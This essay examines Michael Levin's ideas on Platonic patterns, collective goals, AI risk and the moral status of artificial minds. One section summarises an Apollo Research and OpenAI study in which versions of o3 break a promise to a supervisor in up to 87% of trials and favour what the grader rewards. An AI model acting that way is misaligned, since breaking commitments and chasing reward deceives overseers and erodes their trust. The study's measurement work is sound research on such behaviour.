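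Levin told Fridman he had started talking about this only about a year earlier, once he thought researchers could act on it. But he had already hinted at it to GoodAI, describing a "weird, platonic pythagorean kind of view" of where the code in living things comes from. By 2025 he was comparing bodies to thin clients, simple computer terminals that rely on a machine elsewhere. He suspects that AI may draw on patterns that have never had bodies before, so he expects it to be extremely surprising.

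His favourite evidence comes from xenobots, small swimming clusters that his lab makes from frog cells. They have ordinary frog genes, and nothing selected their ancestors for being good xenobots. Yet they gather loose cells into piles that become new xenobots. A more ordinary explanation is that old parts can do new things in new settings. The skin of a frog embryo already has tiny beating hairs, so it isn't very mysterious that a free ball of skin cells swims. That doesn't explain everything xenobots do, but it shows how a behaviour can be new without coming from outside physics.

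Levin also cites rare people who have very little brain tissue but normal intelligence. He says his view predicts such cases, while neuroscience can only accommodate them. But he admits that most people with so little tissue fare worse, and he can't explain the difference.

Levin thinks the patterns form an ordered space, so that finding one helps you find its neighbours. He says that in a few decades researchers will either be able to tell which bodies produce which behaviours or find that the results look random, which would convince him he was wrong.

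This is a fair test of whether the patterns have an order, but not of whether they exist outside physics. Someone who thinks behaviour comes entirely from bodies would also expect similar bodies to behave in similar ways. When Fridman asked whether the space was a real place or just an effective model, Levin answered that science has only metaphors, and the only question is how good they are. If so, researchers could do the mapping without believing in the space.

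Minds also seem unlike mathematical facts because physical events can change them. A few drinks can change how somebody thinks, whereas 23 stays prime whatever happens to the tiles. Levin could say that alcohol affects the terminal and not the pattern, but the more changes he explains this way, the less there is left for the pattern to explain.

The proposal has annoyed people on both sides. Levin says organicists, who think living things are special, enjoy the first part of his talk but dislike hearing that machines get the patterns too. According to Quanta Magazine's *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (2026), he wrote in September that this idea had brought "the most pushback" of all his unpopular positions, and he apologised to colleagues for "any shrapnel".

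In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Abstraction & Idealization* (2026), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argued against Platonism more broadly, without targeting Levin. She said that scientists simplify because human minds are limited, and that they shouldn't assume the resulting mathematics reveals a deeper reality. This objection applies especially to Levin because he thinks what a system can do depends partly on who is observing it. A map of Platonic space might therefore mostly record which tests the researchers chose.

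AI researchers have other ways to explain unprogrammed behaviour. Levin dislikes the word "emergent", which he says "just means you got surprised". He and Irina Rish, who works on neuroscience-inspired AI, discussed emergence and then scaling laws on Machine Learning Street Talk in February 2023. Scaling laws describe how a network's errors fall as its size, data and computing power grow. They partly answer his complaint, because they let researchers forecast a network's overall improvement before they train it. They are much worse at forecasting which particular abilities will appear, so his point about surprise still partly holds.

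Blaise Agüera y Arcas is closer to Levin. He and his colleagues let many random programs interact, and self-replicating programs appeared. He discussed the result on Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape. It is a better example of unprogrammed behaviour than the sorting experiment, and it has a simple explanation. Once a program happens to copy itself, its copies can do the same, so self-replicating programs soon become more common.

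Agüera y Arcas told Cashin-Garbutt (2025), in *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*, that he wasn't even sure life and intelligence were different things, a view Levin would welcome. In Poggio Lab's *Interview Blaise Aguera y Arcas*, Agüera y Arcas said that the point of having a brain is to predict what would follow from different actions and pick the better future. Predicting text isn't enough by that standard, but an agent that plans its next step does something similar.

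On Machine Learning Street Talk on 2 November 2026, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach proposed that consciousness is a learning algorithm that makes a brain coherent. He thinks it may not be much more complicated than the transformer, the design behind most language models, and that self-organising machines might discover it too. The episode linked this to Levin's idea that morphogenesis and the mind may run the same algorithm. Cells would then settle on a consistent body much as neurons settle on a consistent picture of the world.

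Bach and Levin agree that a mind doesn't have to be biological. But in organism.earth's *How a Spiritual Worldview Explains Consciousness* (2025), Bach described life as self-organising software running on biological hardware, while Levin thinks that whether something counts as software depends on the observer. Bach also seems more doubtful than Levin about current language models. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Machine Consciousness and Beyond*, a summary of his 2025 talk, Bach argued that they only simulate experience, using text that humans wrote.

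Most of what Levin says about AI doesn't depend on the Platonic space. Even if every pattern comes from ordinary physics, goal-seeking parts could make machines more robust, and models could have habits that nobody has looked for. Without the space, he would have to give up the idea that building an AI gives a body to a pattern that already existed. He would also lose his main reason for suspecting that engineers can get "free compute" from side effects like clustering. The elements clustered only because the computer was already doing the work of moving them.

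## What does he think follows for AI risk and for artificial minds?

Levin has said much more about how people should treat new kinds of minds than about how to stop those minds from doing harm. When he discusses danger, he mostly says that people may give a machine the wrong goals and that a large system may develop goals nobody gave it.

He described the first problem on The Cognitive Revolution in September 2024, when he and the host, Nathan Labenz, discussed AI that could predict how people will feel. Levin expected such a system to work. But if people asked it to make them feel good, he said, it would soon have them on heroin, and if they asked for long-term health, it might make them miserable for a couple of hours every day. He doesn't know what people should ask for, and he thinks any measure they choose will shape them.

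### The goals of collectives

The second problem comes from his biology. Cells connected by gap junctions share traces of past events, which makes it hard for any one cell to have its own memories and helps them act as one body. Some listeners conclude that people should merge in a similar way. Levin told Labenz that this would be very dangerous and that human societies have tried it a few times, with terrible results. He gave the example of a rock climber who meets some social and personal goals and goes home happy, not at all worried about the skin cells left all over the rock.

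A collective can therefore do well by its own standards while its members do badly. Levin said that nobody knows where a new collective's goals come from, and that learning to predict and manage them is "an existential task for humanity". In his introduction to the episode, Labenz speaks of extreme risks from overly powerful collective intelligences. Levin makes the more modest point that forming a collective doesn't guarantee that it will care about its parts, which would be true of a weak collective too.

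The example shows that you can't learn what a collective wants by asking its members, but you may still be able to learn it from the design. No single part of a thermostat aims at 20 degrees, yet the engineer who built it knows the target. Levin's argument also depends on the premise that systems pursue things their designers never specified. His favourite evidence for this is the sorting experiment, which probably has a simpler explanation. Trained AI models are better evidence, because developers reward certain outputs and hope that the right goals develop, rather than specifying the goals directly.

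The climber still looks after their skin as a whole, because nobody can live without it. Collectives likewise have a reason to protect the members they need. If AI systems come to run much of the economy, people's safety may depend heavily on whether those systems still need them.

Levin sees no hope of a "single alignment", meaning one set of values to build into AI, because people aren't aligned with one another or even fully with themselves. The two hemispheres of a split-brain patient can disagree about whether they like their spouse or believe in God. This is a good objection to giving a machine one final account of the good life, but a weaker one to more limited aims, since people who disagree about God can still agree that a model shouldn't deceive its supervisor.

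### Measuring what a model seeks

Training might accidentally give a model the goal of earning reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to measure this by asking whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it expects its grader to reward. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. It usually rewards what the developers want, so the model's ordinary behaviour can't show which it is following.

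The researchers therefore made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task.

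They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run that included no safety training.

| Version | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78 because the late version kept the promise more often when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. It had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewarded finishing didn't cause it to break the promise.

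The honesty test extended the team's main experiment, which planted beliefs about harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As the training run went on, the grader's preferences gained influence relative to everyone else's. The balance between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law changed much less, which suggests that the growing influence was specific to the grader. The team separately examined whether the late version was just better at absorbing documents and found that this didn't account for the change.

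This is close to Levin's own method of guessing a goal and putting something in its way. Here the researchers guessed two goals and made them conflict. They also theorize that the goal of pleasing the grader comes from training, which should favour it because pleasing the grader is rewarded in almost every task. This is a small part of the science Levin wants, and it doesn't need a Platonic space.

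However, the method can only compare authorities that the researchers thought of beforehand, so it would miss a goal that nobody suspected, which is the kind Levin most expects to find. It also tests single models, not collectives. Højmark and colleagues note that their evidence about o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and that the method may fail on future models that notice someone has planted a belief.

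Levin suggests that engineers could design machines to be easier for people to deal with, whereas he expects evolution to keep living things from becoming too controllable. In nature, a creature that is easy to understand is easy to exploit. Some wasps, for instance, can prompt the cells of an oak leaf to build a spiky red gall. Machines designed this way could have the same weakness, because a model that its owner can steer easily may be just as easy for an attacker to steer.

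### What should replace us?

Labenz told Levin that several companies seem to be trying to build a superintelligence, that nobody has a good answer about how to make it safe, and that he would feel something was lost if a mindless optimiser took over.

Levin agreed that the mindless version "doesn't sound too exciting". But he said children always replace their parents and abandon many of their values, so the only question is what we want to be replaced by. He would be glad to see the universe filled with free, creative and compassionate agents, even if they looked nothing like us. He finds it outrageous to think that people might still have bad backs and short lives a thousand years from now.

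He returned to the subject in March 2025 on The Trajectory, in a series about which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future. In Faggella's *Unfolding New Paradigms of Posthuman Intelligence*, Levin argued that we shouldn't treat our present bodies as the best possible ones. He and Faggella also discussed whether future beings might be more compassionate than we are, and whether new forms of intelligence might have different priorities from ours.

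Levin's concept of a cognitive light cone measures how big someone's goals are, not whether they are kind. *Does a Worm Have Thoughts?*, McCormick's profile for LIFE, gives Buddhist monks who care about all living things a larger cone than most people. The concept can make greater compassion sound like a natural result of greater intelligence, but a conqueror planning a thousand-year empire has a large cone too.

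The comparison with children also leaves out how the replacement happens. Children grow up slowly, among adults who can influence them, and they don't normally kill their parents. A compassionate machine presumably wouldn't kill people either, but that leaves Labenz's problem of how anyone could make sure the machine was compassionate, and Levin gave no method in his reply.

### Synthbiosis

Levin hopes instead for what he calls synthbiosis, a good shared life among natural, engineered and hybrid beings. In *Scaling Intelligence in Biology, Artificial Life, and Beyond*, a talk he gave at Google X in April 2025, he said that GPT-4 had come up with the word. He explained it as getting better at recognising other minds and treating them ethically. According to Levin Lab, he spoke at the Santa Fe Institute in September 2026 on a foundation for synthbiosis.

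Levin (2025) also argues in *Artificial Intelligences* that humans can't flourish without appreciating the range of possible beings, because they will modify themselves as well as build new beings.

In his essay for Noema magazine, *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI* (2024), Levin asks readers to describe the future they want, not just the ones they fear. He wants anyone who writes about these subjects to say what they think about the mind of a paramecium and the moral standing of a cyborg. He also wants schools to teach that where minds can arise is still an open question.

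These requests are reasonable, but they give governments and AI companies no guidance on what to do next year. The essay says that a "hyper-focus" on language models distracts from harder questions, and it urges readers to move past "the facile stories of what could go wrong". It doesn't discuss misuse, lost jobs or an AI that escapes human control. That omission is harder to defend now that models act on their own for hours than it was in 2024, when most only answered questions.

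### Who deserves moral concern?

The Noema essay answers critics of an earlier essay, *The Space Of Possible Minds*. The earlier essay opens by describing, in terms that fit people as well as machines, problem-solvers made of networked components. Many of these problem-solvers have high IQs, but they often make mistakes and confabulate.

Levin says people used to decide how to treat something by asking what it looked like, what it was made of and where it came from. He thinks none of these questions works any more. In the film *Ex Machina*, a man cuts his own arm to find out whether he is a robot. Levin asks why the answer should matter so much to him. If the man found gears, he ought to conclude that gears can form a true mind, since he already knows he has one.

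He reasons the same way about how a being came to exist. If mutation and selection could produce beings with emotions and an inner perspective, he sees no reason why engineers could never do so.

This removes two bad reasons for excluding machines, but it gives no reason to include any particular one. The man in the film can rely on his own experience, and nobody has that kind of evidence about a language model. Levin also blames much of the resistance to his view on insecurity and a fear that there isn't enough love to go around. That may be true of some critics, but it doesn't answer someone like Jaeger, who has an argument about what machine parts can and can't replace.

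Levin came closer to a positive test in Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Discussion with Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock 2*, where he said that beings count morally if they "matter to themselves". He uses different standards for intelligence. A chess program finds good moves far more efficiently than blind search would, but that doesn't mean it minds losing. His experiments measure what a system can do, so they don't yet measure whether it matters to itself.

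McShea, a biologist at Duke University, thinks machines lack motivation. A person asked to recognise a face might say they don't feel like it, but a language model never says this. Levin said that if he had to bet, he would agree, though people may not have asked the models in the right way. Even if a model did say this, it would prove little, because a developer could easily train it to.

McShea said he has sympathy for pigs, much less for mosquitoes and pretty much none for rocks. He then asked whether anyone was close to making something on the level of a pig. Levin guessed that most and perhaps all AI so far was "somewhere in the rock-to-mosquito territory" and said he wasn't worried yet. So Levin thinks current models deserve little moral concern, or possibly none. But he said people needed to be humble about this, and in the Noema essay he called it premature to place any given AI on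 the spectrum.

Mark Solms has a team working on AI based on feeling, and Levin is concerned because he thinks they might succeed. He said farming pigs is already a nightmare, but at least each extra pig takes some effort to produce. Software that mattered morally as much as a pig would be trivial to copy.

But people can already copy today's models, and large numbers of copies could make even mosquito-level concern significant. If one running copy deserved a millionth of the concern we owe a pig, a billion copies would together deserve as much as a thousand pigs. Levin's "not worried yet" therefore depends on each copy deserving almost as little concern as a rock, or on small amounts of concern not adding up across copies.

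Levin has acted on this worry. He told Labenz that he had started a paper on what separates morally important agents from current systems and how someone could build such agents. He decided not to discuss some of it anywhere because he doesn't want to be responsible, although he expects somebody else to work it out. That decision fits awkwardly with his advice to engineers to build machines out of goal-seeking parts. He said on the podcast that the best outcome would be useful language models with very little agency. The danger, he said, was that they wouldn't be useful enough, so people would turn to designs closer to biology. Language models have since become extremely useful, which weakens the motive to try those designs. But they have also become much better at pursuing goals, so they may have more agency than he hoped.

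### From a spectrum to a rule

Placing minds on a spectrum doesn't settle whether a company may delete a thousand copies of a model. In the Google X talk, Levin dismissed "proof of humanity certificates" as magical thinking, but the law needs cutoffs, as he recognises in the case of adulthood. Rules can be graded, though. Many countries regulate experiments on mice more strictly than experiments on flies, and they could require more care with AI systems that pass more tests. Somebody would still have to make a moral judgement, which can't be determined by experiment, about how much concern each result warrants.

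The spectrum also gives no way to weigh future minds against present ones. Babcock, a philosopher of science, asked on the podcast why beings who already exist should count for more than those who might exist. Levin had some sympathy for the idea that we have a duty to bring about beings with a greater capacity for thought and enjoyment, but he called these tough problems and didn't try to settle them. If that duty is strong, the interests of trillions of possible minds could outweigh almost anything we owe people alive today. Levin's medical research on regrowing limbs, by contrast, would help patients who already exist.

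His framework allows for both failing to recognise a mind and seeing one where there is none, but the Noema essay focuses on the first mistake. The second can also do harm. People might hesitate to shut down a harmful system, or spend money on software instead of on helping animals.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, thinks the main danger would be a loss of control. He argues that models will become very hard to control if they are taught in training that their welfare matters, TechSpot reported in December 2026. Levin Lab's list of interviews ends in March 2026, before Suleyman's remarks, so it includes no reply from Levin.

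The o3 experiment makes Suleyman's worry plausible, because documents that only described what other people wanted changed how often the model did what it had said it would do. But the planted beliefs were about graders and bosses, and a belief about the model's own welfare might have a different effect or none.

Suleyman objects to what developers might teach a model, while Levin asks what the model is. A laboratory could investigate whether anything matters to a model without telling it that something does. Levin has good reason to prefer this approach, because a model's statements about its welfare would be poor evidence if it had learned to make them.

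The two views conflict more sharply over advanced minds. Levin writes that people should enter two-way relationships with minds at the upper end of the spectrum and allow themselves to be vulnerable to them. Friends do this too, but usually after they have had a chance to judge each other's intentions. A system could respond to reasons, and so sit high on Levin's spectrum, while still wanting something that would harm us.
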